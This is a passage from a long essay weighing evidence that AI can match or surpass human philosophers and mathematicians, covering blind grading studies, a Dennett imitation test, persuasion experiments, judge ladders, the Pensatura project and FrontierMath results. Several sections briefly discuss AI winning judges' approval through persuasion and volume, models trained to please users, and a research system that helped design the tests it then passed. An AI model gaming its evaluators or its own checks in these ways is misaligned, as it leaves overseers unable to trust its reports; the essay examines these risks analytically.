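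The same participant had a better-founded complaint. When the participant tried to derive an absurd conclusion from a model's argument for free will, the model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The blind grading could not have detected this weakness, because graders saw a single answer to each question and never a reply to their own objections. Philosophers do much of their work by responding to criticism, so the participant had a good reason to ask for more than a polished answer. The new demand is also fair, since human philosophers have to meet it too.

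The demand for lived experience is harder to defend as a standard for philosophical work. It concerns the author's life rather than the text, so no answer could satisfy it, however good.

The order of events also weakens the charge that the participants ignored the evidence. If the researchers followed the procedure they describe, they interviewed the participants each year before that year's grading. At the 2025 interviews, the participants had therefore completed only the two rounds in which the professors scored higher, and Meng and colleagues don't report telling them the results. Interviewing the participants again after they learned that they had graded the AI above the professors would have been a much better test of whether they change their minds.

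### A contest with eminent judges and no human rivals

In autumn 2026, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore organised a contest for philosophical essays by AI. Their announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, allowed each entrant up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to do most of the writing, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. The committee includes several prominent philosophers, such as David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics. Three prizes total $6,000, and another $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

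The judges are far better placed to recognise outstanding philosophy than the graders in the three-year study, most of whom were not professors. But the contest has no human essays for comparison, so a first prize will show only that an essay was the best entry. The judges also know that AI wrote most of what they are reading. Thornley and Goodsell could have learned more by mixing in unpublished essays by leading philosophers without telling the judges which essays those were.

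The contest also doesn't separate the AI's ability from the user's. An entrant can generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three, and choosing them takes philosophical taste. Autonomous AI agents may enter, but only if a person gives a real name and handles the correspondence. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) reports that an agent calling itself Clips wrote an essay of about 2,300 words and then contacted Weinberg because this rule was causing it difficulty. If such an agent won, it would still take careful investigation to establish that nobody had steered it.

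Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but notes that it leans towards technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect LLMs to do better. David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, has similar expectations. His guest post on Daily Nous, *AI for Philosophy* (2026), names decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, among the most promising areas because they allow some checking. An excellent AI essay on decision theory would be an achievement, but weak evidence of how well AI could write about love or political legitimacy.

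### Passing for Daniel Dennett

The best-known early experiment asked readers to identify an author rather than grade quality. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. They then put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that the team collected four answers from the model for each question, and that 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time. People with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

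A trade publication nevertheless announced that the model's answers were "indistinguishable" from Dennett's (AI Data Analytics Network's *AI Impersonates Philosopher in New Study*). A score of 51% sounds like a coin toss, but it isn't one when there are five answers to choose from. In a simple model, an expert either recognises Dennett's answer, with probability *k*, or guesses:

$$k + (1-k)\times 0.2 = 0.51, \quad\text{so}\quad k \approx 0.39$$

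On this model, the experts recognised him about 39% of the time. Given only two answers to choose from, they would have been right about 69% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

A review of LLMs in research, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), more accurately describes the experts' success as above chance but less robust than anticipated. It then concludes that LLMs can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialist readers. The experiment doesn't establish that. A model can reproduce Dennett's favourite examples and turns of phrase without matching the quality of his arguments, and readers who don't know his work well have only a general impression of how a philosopher sounds.

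This kind of test would also lower the score of an AI that gave clearer and deeper answers than Dennett, because experts would quickly learn to spot them. A current model could probably imitate him much better than GPT-3 did, but even a perfect imitation would not show whether the model could have developed his views in the first place.

### When readers prefer the machine

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

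Appiah is a leading philosopher, so in one respect this comparison is more demanding than the one with the 11 professors. But he writes the column for newspaper readers who want help with a personal problem, and his reputation among philosophers rests on other work. The judges were members of the public, and their ratings measure perceived expertise. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that people like, so a chatbot may do better when the public rates its advice than when specialists challenge it.

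In experiments on fiction, preferences depended on who was judging. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers from graduate writing programmes compete with three LLMs at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, 28 expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained the models further on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI version in both cases.

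Chakrabarty and Dhillon would have missed the experts' strong preference for human writing, and its later reversal, if they had asked only lay judges. Philosophers might similarly disagree with the public about moral advice, but Dillion's ratings can't show whether they do. The reversal also shows how quickly such results become outdated, since further training on the right texts was enough to cause it.

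Readers' opinion of a text can also depend on who they think wrote it. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and her team at Villanova University gave more than 1,600 people one of six short stories, three of them by ChatGPT. They labeled each story as written by a human or an AI, sometimes falsely. Readers rated the AI's stories higher on average, but they also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human, regardless of the real author. Showing readers the real authors would therefore have lowered the AI stories' ratings relative to the human ones.

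### What it takes to be better

A chatbot's essay on free will can pass for Dennett's because it sounds like him, and readers can prefer it to his because it is easier to follow or flatters their opinions. To be better philosophy, it has to make more progress on the problem, perhaps by answering an objection that defeated earlier views or by showing that two sides share a false assumption. An essay that does this might still be easy to recognise as a chatbot's work and unpleasant to read. Kant's prose is difficult, and few people would choose it over a good textbook's.

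Expert preference is better evidence of quality than imitation if the experts are responding to the argument, but a skilled persuader can mislead experts too. A solution to a philosophical problem that survives years of criticism would be stronger evidence. Strohmaier, who is optimistic about AI in philosophy, says there are no well-documented cases of AI systems solving such problems. He adds that the prose of AI papers is often atrocious without heavy revision, and that AI models tend to dwell on minor technical points. Meng's participants, by contrast, gave GPT-4.5 an average of 4.6 for clarity, but writing a whole paper takes more sense of proportion than answering a set question.

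Some tests of AI and philosophy measure opinions rather than ability. *Philosophy Bench* (2026) measures the moral leanings of AI models. In *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks philosophers for their views on the main questions in the field. A model could agree with most philosophers on every question without being able to defend any of its answers, or hold a very unpopular view and argue for it brilliantly, as some great philosophers have.

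*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closer to measuring ability, because it ranks models by how well they judge philosophical arguments. Newer models typically did better than older ones of the same kind. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, for example, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. They might have done worse, because developers train models to please users, which can encourage them to agree too readily, and because safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Judging arguments is a large part of philosophy, but a ranking of models can't show how far the best of them is from a leading philosopher.

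### What a fair test would look like

A fair test needs new questions, because models are trained on many answers to the standard ones. Philosophers from several fields could write the questions after the model's training has finished and keep them secret until the test. They should choose questions for their philosophical interest. Meng's participants instead chose the ones they thought would best expose a machine, which could put the AI at a disadvantage. The best philosophers also decide for themselves which questions to ask, so each contestant should choose a topic for part of the test.

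The human contestants should be leading philosophers, chosen by colleagues from different schools, with enough money and time to do serious work. All the entries should be the same length. The organisers would have to make sure, by supervision or other means, that the humans didn't use AI. They couldn't use recent journal articles instead, because Noichl's estimate on Daily Nous indicates that some involve AI assistance. Articles from before ChatGPT would avoid this problem, but the judges might know them and they would probably be in the model's training data.

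Keeping the judges blind has become difficult. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which evaluates 72 AI models, claims in its title that the leading ones can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. Judges might therefore find out which it was by pasting an essay into a chatbot. They should promise not to use chatbots this way, and after grading they should guess the author of each essay and say how sure they are. If the AI does much worse with the judges who recognised it, their attitude to AI may explain some of the difference. Hiding the author also removes expert authorship, which Schwitzgebel treats as evidence on Daily Nous, but judges who have agreed to read the whole essay don't need that evidence.

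It would help to test ideas and prose separately. *Frontier models need only one text* distinguishes documents by whether a person or a model supplied the ideas, and whether a person or a model wrote the prose. An experiment could use all the combinations:

| | Human prose | AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | A philosopher writes the essay | A model writes up a philosopher's argument |
| **AI ideas** | A philosopher writes up a model's argument | A model writes the essay |

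If the judges give high grades to everything in the right-hand column, they are mainly rewarding the AI's prose. If they favour the bottom row, the AI has better ideas. The philosophers who write up a model's arguments would have to avoid fixing flaws in them, and the model would need similar instructions for writing up the philosophers' arguments.

After the judges grade the essays, a critic should send each author the best objections to their essay, and the judges should grade the replies too. This would test for the weakness that Meng's participant found when he attacked the argument for free will. The critics shouldn't know who wrote the essays either, because they might attack the AI's essays more harshly.

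The judges should be specialists in the topic, and the researchers should publish how far they agreed. Suppose two judges each read the same pairs of essays, one by a philosopher and one by an AI, and choose the same winner in 70% of them. That sounds like strong agreement, but two judges who each chose the AI in half of the pairs at random would agree 50% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

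$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.4$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Averaging over more judges can make up for modest agreement. If the correlation between any two judges' grades is *r*, the reliability of the average over *n* judges is

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between judges is 0.3, one judge's grades have a reliability of 0.3, the average of five judges' grades has a reliability of 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. Some disagreement may be about philosophy itself, so the researchers should also report results by the judges' school of philosophy. If specialists in logic preferred the AI and specialists in Hegel preferred the philosophers, a single average would hide that difference. High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate grades, because judges will also agree if they all overrate smooth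 prose.

The test would have to be fairly large. If the AI's true win rate were 60%, researchers would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of ruling out an even match at the usual significance level. They should also publish results for each philosopher, because an AI that wins 60% of its comparisons overall might still lose most of those against the two or three strongest philosophers.

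## Whether philosophy better than ours could be built and recognised

A well-run contest between chatbots and leading philosophers would show whose essays specialists admire more but not whose conclusions are true, because nobody can check most philosophical answers by proof, experiment or waiting to see what happens. *The Unfinishable Map*, a self-published account of a project in which AI agents review philosophical articles, points out that metaphysical arguments have no equivalent of the tests that coding agents run on their programs.

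*Can AI do philosophy?* is a 2026 guest essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, written by Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who was visiting the group at the time. Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't say when this might happen. Even if AI never finds those answers, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it will probably get closer to them than people do.

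Bentham's Bulldog rates the models' current answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is a general impression, not the result of a test. It is much less favourable than Weisberg's claim about 95% of published papers, which Weinberg quotes, or the blind grades that put GPT-4.5 ahead of professors. The assessments differ partly because the tasks do, since Weisberg has a human steering the work and the graders read answers to set questions.

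The essay predicts that later models will become at least somewhat better than the best human philosophers at stating claims precisely and finding objections. It also predicts that this will settle little, because excellent philosophers disagree about nearly every major question, and excellent AI philosophers may too. AI could therefore surpass the best human thinkers in philosophical skill without resolving questions such as whether it is wrong to eat animals.

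### The analogy with evolved reason

Much of Bentham's Bulldog's optimism comes from the idea that people already know things they can't check. For example, they know that stars that have moved beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old and didn't come into being five minutes ago with an appearance of age. Less obvious examples in the essay include the falsity of logical positivism, the once-influential view that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or experience could confirm it.

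Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children. General reasoning helped with that, and our ability to do philosophy was a by-product. AI developers want systems that think clearly about important subjects, which is much closer to philosophical ability than reproduction is, so Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to end up better at philosophy than we are. Progress might also be quick, because philosophers rarely need to wait for a physical experiment.

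Humans may have insight into ethics only because moral truths depend on human attitudes, such as what we would value under ideal conditions. According to the essay, this couldn't explain any knowledge we have about God or the nature of time, which don't depend on our attitudes. If moral truths did depend on our attitudes, AI would have an easier job, since researchers can study what people value.

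Another worry is that a system that has never felt pain may not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models pick up human intuitions from text and already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. The essay also suggests building conscious AI to do the moral thinking if that isn't enough. This helps less than it seems to, because whether a machine is conscious is itself a philosophical question, and nobody knows how to check the answer.

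I think the analogy is weakest where it compares evolution with deliberate training. Developers can train a model to be better at philosophy only if they can tell when it has improved, and without checkable answers they have to rely on someone's opinion of its work. The human case is also only partly encouraging, because evolved reason produced Aristotle and Kant, but philosophers still disagree about free will after more than two thousand years.

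### Philosophical ability as a by-product

The simplest route would be for developers to keep building more capable general systems, with philosophical ability emerging without special effort, as it did in humans. Bentham's Bulldog considers this possible but "could see things going either way". Some evidence for it is that philosophers' grades for the models rose steeply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI built both as general-purpose systems.

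Better reasoning might make an AI's beliefs consistent without making them true. One AI might start from the belief that only pleasure and pain matter, and another from the belief that breaking a promise is wrong even when it does some good. Each could remove every contradiction from its view and answer every objection, and they might end up further apart than they began. If they disagreed about physics instead, an experiment would eventually count against one of them.

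Bentham's Bulldog replies that whatever makes a system outstanding at checkable work may also give it better starting points. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. The reply is convincing for mistakes that also cause errors in checkable work. A system insensitive to the difference between a thousand deaths and a million would make bad predictions about epidemics, and training would tend to correct it. But a mistaken view about promises wouldn't make a system worse at physics problems.

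### A ladder of judges

The essay's second route uses judges. Most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of recent decades, did outstanding work, though they couldn't match it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to exploit this gap repeatedly:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they reach conclusions the graders accept.
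2. Developers modify the systems to earn higher grades, until they are somewhat better than the graders.
3. These systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

How high the ladder goes depends on what happens to the gap. Suppose the first judges can recognise work up to 10 points above their own level, on some scale of philosophical ability, and each generation climbs as far as its judges can see. If the gap shrinks to a fraction *r* of its previous size each round, the total gain after *n* rounds is

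$$G_n = 10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = 10 \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

When the gap halves each time, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. When the gap stays at 10, the formula's first version just adds 10 every round, and the gain has no limit. Here are the total gains for these and two other cases:

| Rounds | Gap halves | Gap shrinks by a tenth | Gap is 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 … | Gap stays at 10 |
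|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 41 | 22.8 | 50 |
| 10 | just under 20 | 65.1 | 29.3 | 100 |
| 100 | just under 20 | just under 100 | 51.9 | 1,000 |
| Limit | 20 | 100 | none | none |

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the gap might eventually close but would find it a bit surprising if it did so abruptly. The ladder can have a ceiling without an abrupt close, because it has one whenever the gap shrinks by the same proportion each round, even if that proportion is small. The fourth column shows that a gap can also shrink towards nothing without creating a ceiling if it shrinks slowly enough, and nobody knows which column describes philosophy.

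A ladder with a low ceiling might still surpass the best human thinkers. The ladder with the halving gap passes the best living philosopher in the third round if she is 15 points above the first judges, but never reaches her if she is 25 points above them. If the best philosophers do the first round of judging themselves, any gap is enough, as long as they can recognise work better than their own. The history of philosophy gives some reason to doubt that they can. David Hume complained that his *Treatise of Human Nature*, now a classic, made almost no impression when it came out.

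The ladder could also lead to different philosophies. An ideal follower of Kant might be as skilled as an ideal utilitarian, who evaluates actions by how much well-being they produce, and judges who reward skill alone would have no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog answers that ethics may be like biology, where anyone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. But competent biologists accept evolution because of fossils and DNA, which would have persuaded them even if their teachers had been wrong. It isn't clear what would play this role in ethics.

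Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions on which they agree. How much agreement proves depends on how separate the ladders are. If five AI philosophers each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, then a unanimous answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5 + 0.3^5} \approx 98.6\%$$

provided that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the five learned the same opinion from the same books, the figure stays at 70%. Today's leading models train on overlapping collections of text, and all the ladders would start with judges from one profession, so the true figure would probably be much closer to 70% than to 98.6%.

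### Convincing a judge and being right

Developers who train AI to win judges' approval may get an AI that is good at winning approval. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI already is in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

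The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, they shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, after subtracting what people gave without any appeal.

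The AI and the debaters argued for the same ten positions, so the AI can't have led because its conclusions were closer to the truth. It could have given better reasons, but much of its advantage seems to come from quantity. An average AI reply was 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

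The number of factual claims a persuader made, accurate or not, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were bad at noticing them. The correlation between a partner's share of false claims and a participant's suspicion that the partner had made things up was only 0.05.

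Professional philosophers would surely be harder to fool than online survey participants, and philosophical essays contain fewer factual claims than policy arguments. But a model could still overwhelm a philosopher with distinctions and objections, each plausible on its own, that would take days to examine. In later rounds, the judges would be AI systems with their own weaknesses, and they could pass on a preference for certain kinds of argument to every later generation. If the judges had a 10% chance in each round of mistaking a more persuasive model for a better one, they would avoid this mistake in all ten rounds only 35% of the time.

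The experiments suggest that, as precautions, judges could limit the length of essays and grade them again much later. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A second grading might therefore reduce the influence of first impressions, although it could also penalise good arguments that the judges had forgotten.

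Judges can also reject a correct answer. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter predicts that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to accept it when a superintelligent AI tells us that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, is false. If that happened, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the philosophers were being stubborn or had spotted an error.

### Shulman's plan

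Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, has proposed a plan for philosophy that relies less on anyone's taste. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said we shouldn't doubt that advanced technology will make very good science and forecasting possible. His plan would use success in these fields, where results can be checked, to choose between ways of reasoning.

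As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. The systems might differ, for example, in whether they favour intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and in whether they prefer the simplest theory or the one that fits the data most closely. The developers would then test them all on mathematics, physical science, forecasting and other fields with checkable answers. They would put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best, or combine the answers of several.

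The ladder relies on people to recognise good reasoning, whereas Shulman's plan uses results to identify it. The obvious risk is that the methods that work best on checkable questions are the wrong ones for philosophy. Experiments show that a preference for simple theories has served physicists well, but philosophers disagree about whether ethics is simple. If several things matter morally, a system that strongly prefers simple theories might confidently conclude that only one does.

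Suppose the winning system scores two standard deviations above the average on checkable questions. If the correlation between skill at those questions and skill at philosophy is 0.5, we should expect it to be one standard deviation above average in philosophy, but only 0.2 standard deviations above if the correlation is 0.1. To measure the correlation directly, we would need to score the philosophical answers, which nobody can do.

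Researchers could run some indirect tests. They could pick the reasoning methods that work best in mathematics, then see whether those methods also work best in forecasting. If success didn't carry over even between fields where answers can be checked, it would be unlikely to carry over to philosophy. Researchers could also use questions that philosophers once debated and scientists later answered. For example, Kant thought we could know without observation that space obeys Euclid's geometry, and general relativity showed that it doesn't quite. They could put such questions to an AI that had read nothing written after 1850. But questions that science could answer may not be typical of philosophy.

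Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right reasoning may differ between the two domains, but replies that Shulman's plan gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. If the plan fails, it is hard to see what else could assure us that an AI philosopher is right. Another Forethought reader quotes this reply but remains sympathetic to the objection. That seems reasonable, since even the best available method can be unreliable. The reply is a good argument for trying the plan, but a much weaker one for letting its winner make irreversible decisions.

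### Strohmaier's case for large-scale computation

All three routes concern future systems much more capable than today's. Strohmaier argued in October 2026 that existing technology is enough to change philosophy if people spend enough money running it. He predicts that philosophy will become "capital-intensive", with AI systems driving a significant share of the research.

Strohmaier's argument starts from the way philosophical questions depend on one another. Someone who works on a question in metaphysics may need results from the philosophy of language, the theory of knowledge or physics, and no individual can follow all the relevant debates. AI agents could search these debates for relevant statements, translate published theories into formal language and use software to look for counterexamples. Strohmaier accepts that current models have limited originality, but he thinks the originality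 they showed in finding a new way to multiply small matrices is enough for trying out many formal versions of a theory.

Ten philosophical debates with four possible positions each allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of views. Philosophers have examined only a tiny fraction of them, so it might be worth having a computer check the rest for consistency. It might find that most contain hidden contradictions. Even if it eliminated 99.9%, about a thousand would remain, and philosophers would need something other than consistency to choose between them.

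Counterexamples have a similar limit. One rule for making decisions is to always choose the option whose worst outcome is best. A program could quickly find that this rule requires choosing a guaranteed dollar over a coin toss that pays either 99 cents or a million dollars. Anyone can verify that the rule has this consequence, but calling it a bad consequence is a judgement, although nearly everyone shares it in this case. In harder cases, a defender of the theory can accept the strange result or object that the formal version misrepresents the theory.

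Some checking is possible in the formal areas of philosophy. Outside them, Strohmaier expects AI to explore thousands of possible moves in a debate and different ways of combining the judgements that philosophers have recorded. This would help to establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium", a state in which a position's principles and its judgements about particular cases support each other. That is a more modest goal than finding the truth, since several incompatible positions might reach this state. It would still be a large advance in a field where people often don't know whether their opponents' views are consistent.

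### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros used to have more modest hopes for AI in philosophy. In their 2023 paper *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, they argued that AI tools could help the field as much as writing did. They had in mind tools that find relevant literature, relate positions in different debates, translate arguments into logic, or answer as Philippa Foot might have. They explicitly set aside the idea of machines that do philosophy themselves.

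Both have since moved into the software industry and built a prototype of such a machine, called Pensatura, which Clay (2026) presents in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*. It is meant to provide "philosophy on demand", fast and deep enough to inform important decisions. One of his examples is an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped to design the tests it then passed. The company has to consider how the tests came about to judge how much the result counts, and it needs further arguments about risk and responsibility to decide what it may do with that evidence.

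Pensatura divides a question into many AI tasks for studying sources, developing arguments, looking for objections and assembling an overall answer. It keeps the results in a permanent record so that later inquiries can build on or challenge them. For each argument, the record lists the premises and includes a separate claim about how strongly they support the conclusion, which can have objections of its own. When Pensatura interprets a philosopher, it keeps rival readings and separates what the philosopher argued from later improvements.

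This structure makes it easier to locate a weakness. Suppose an argument needs five premises, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the claim that they support the conclusion also has a 90% chance of being right, the argument has only a 53% chance of succeeding, although the conclusion might still be true for other reasons. A confidently written essay can hide this drop in probability. Pensatura has what its builders call "machinery for probabilistic assessment", but a person or system still has to estimate the probabilities that go into it.

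The prototype also uses Lean, a program that checks proofs and has become important in mathematics. Clay and Ontiveros's earlier article gives an example of an argument Lean could check. The first premise is that there could be a physical duplicate of me that isn't conscious. The second is that, if so, eliminative materialism is false. (Eliminative materialists deny that some or all of the mental states we ordinarily talk about exist.) Lean could certify that the two premises together imply that eliminative materialism is false, but it can't help settle whether the premises are true, which is what philosophers disagree about.

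Clay reports that Pensatura already processes around two billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or roughly 15,000 books' worth of text, including both what it reads and what it writes. He expects the daily total to reach hundreds of billions of tokens by the end of March 2027. These figures come from the builders and measure how much computation Pensatura uses, not how good its philosophy is. Clay also finds the prototype more impressive than he imagined in 2019, though he is not an impartial judge.

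He wants the system's work to be good enough to challenge the best philosophers working on a question, and eventually to be beyond the reach of any human team. He also asks philosophers to help formulate the system's aims and to investigate when its philosophy would count as a success. The request is sensible, but it means he is building the system before anyone has settled how to recognise that it works. Its first subject, the ethics and theory of AI research, adds a complication, because a company that pays for an answer about how far to trust its own AI may prefer a particular answer.

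### Philosophy as a supply of answers

Justin Weinberg, who published Clay's post on Daily Nous, introduced it with some reservations. He doubts the idea, central to the project, that the point of philosophy is to produce answers. He also worries about the project's drive towards "philosophical efficiency" and about what such technology might one day replace. He adds that if Pensatura comes close to working, it will be a fascinating and philosophically important technology.

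A person who asks whether to forgive a friend, or whether life has a purpose, may gain little from a correct answer, because part of what they want is to understand for themselves. But a company that has to decide by Friday how much authority to give an AI system needs an answer, and a well-argued one is better than a guess. Weinberg's reservations therefore apply much more strongly to AI as a replacement for philosophy in general than to the use Clay describes first.

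Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule*, an essay about AI and the humanities, concludes that AI may have what Aristotle called *techne*, the skill of following procedures to produce something, but can't have *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to know what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle thought that young people could excel at geometry but couldn't have practical wisdom, because it takes long experience of particular cases.

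If that is right, Pensatura might be excellent at general theory and poor at the decisions Clay wants it to inform. But the argument assumes AI is a set of fixed rules, which describes older programs better than language models. No programmer wrote rules for a language model's answers, and it learned from descriptions of more particular situations than anyone could live through. We could partly test whether reading about experience can replace having it by checking how the system's advice turned out, at least where advisers and critics agree on what a good outcome would be.

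Clay and Ontiveros's own account of progress is compatible with Weinberg's concern. Their earlier article assumed, for the sake of argument, that philosophy progresses when philosophers come to hold more true beliefs about its questions, or come closer to holding them. This had to happen in the field as a whole, so one isolated thinker finding the truth wouldn't be enough. By that measure, a record full of correct and original arguments would not be progress until philosophers had read and absorbed them, and two billion tokens a day will make that difficult.

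## Mathematics and forecasting, where answers can be checked

Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and forecasters eventually find out whether an event happened. Claims that AI has outdone the best people are therefore much easier to test in these fields than in philosophy. In both fields, AI matched or passed the leading humans at some tasks in little more than a year.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

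In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, with 50 problems. The best system at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

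The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system loses marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a system that could solve every problem would have scored 58% on the old set, not 5%, so most of the improvement must be real.

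Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the problems that AI was solving by the end of 2025 as designed for top human experts alone. Those experts work in different areas, and a specialist in one would struggle with most problems from the others. Astra has therefore probably answered more questions across the whole set than any individual could, although at least one mathematician had already found the answer to each question.

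### What Lean checks

A computer can check a Tier 4 answer against a key, but an unsolved problem has no key, so someone has to check the proof. People increasingly check AI proofs with Lean, a proof checker that Pensatura also uses.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. Most build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. This means nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

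Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. We define an even number as twice a whole number. If the two numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), and Lean accepts the proof. Now suppose we carelessly define an even number as four times a whole number. The sum is then 4(*a* + *b*), and Lean accepts this proof too. Every step is valid, but we have proved a different theorem from the one we wanted.

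OpenAI released ten results in August (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The AI generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

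Lean also can't check the version of a proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example with the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof of this, which relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code passed. The theorem is true, and the written proof is still wrong.

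### Sixty-eight open problems

Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Bloom replied that "open" in his catalogue only meant that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

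For a cleaner test, Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that he chose them for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A system passes only if it proves or disproves the statement in Lean within $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem.

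Epoch AI tested five models. Four solved nothing, and Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. One took it 15 hours and the other 16. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports five solved problems in all:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
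| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

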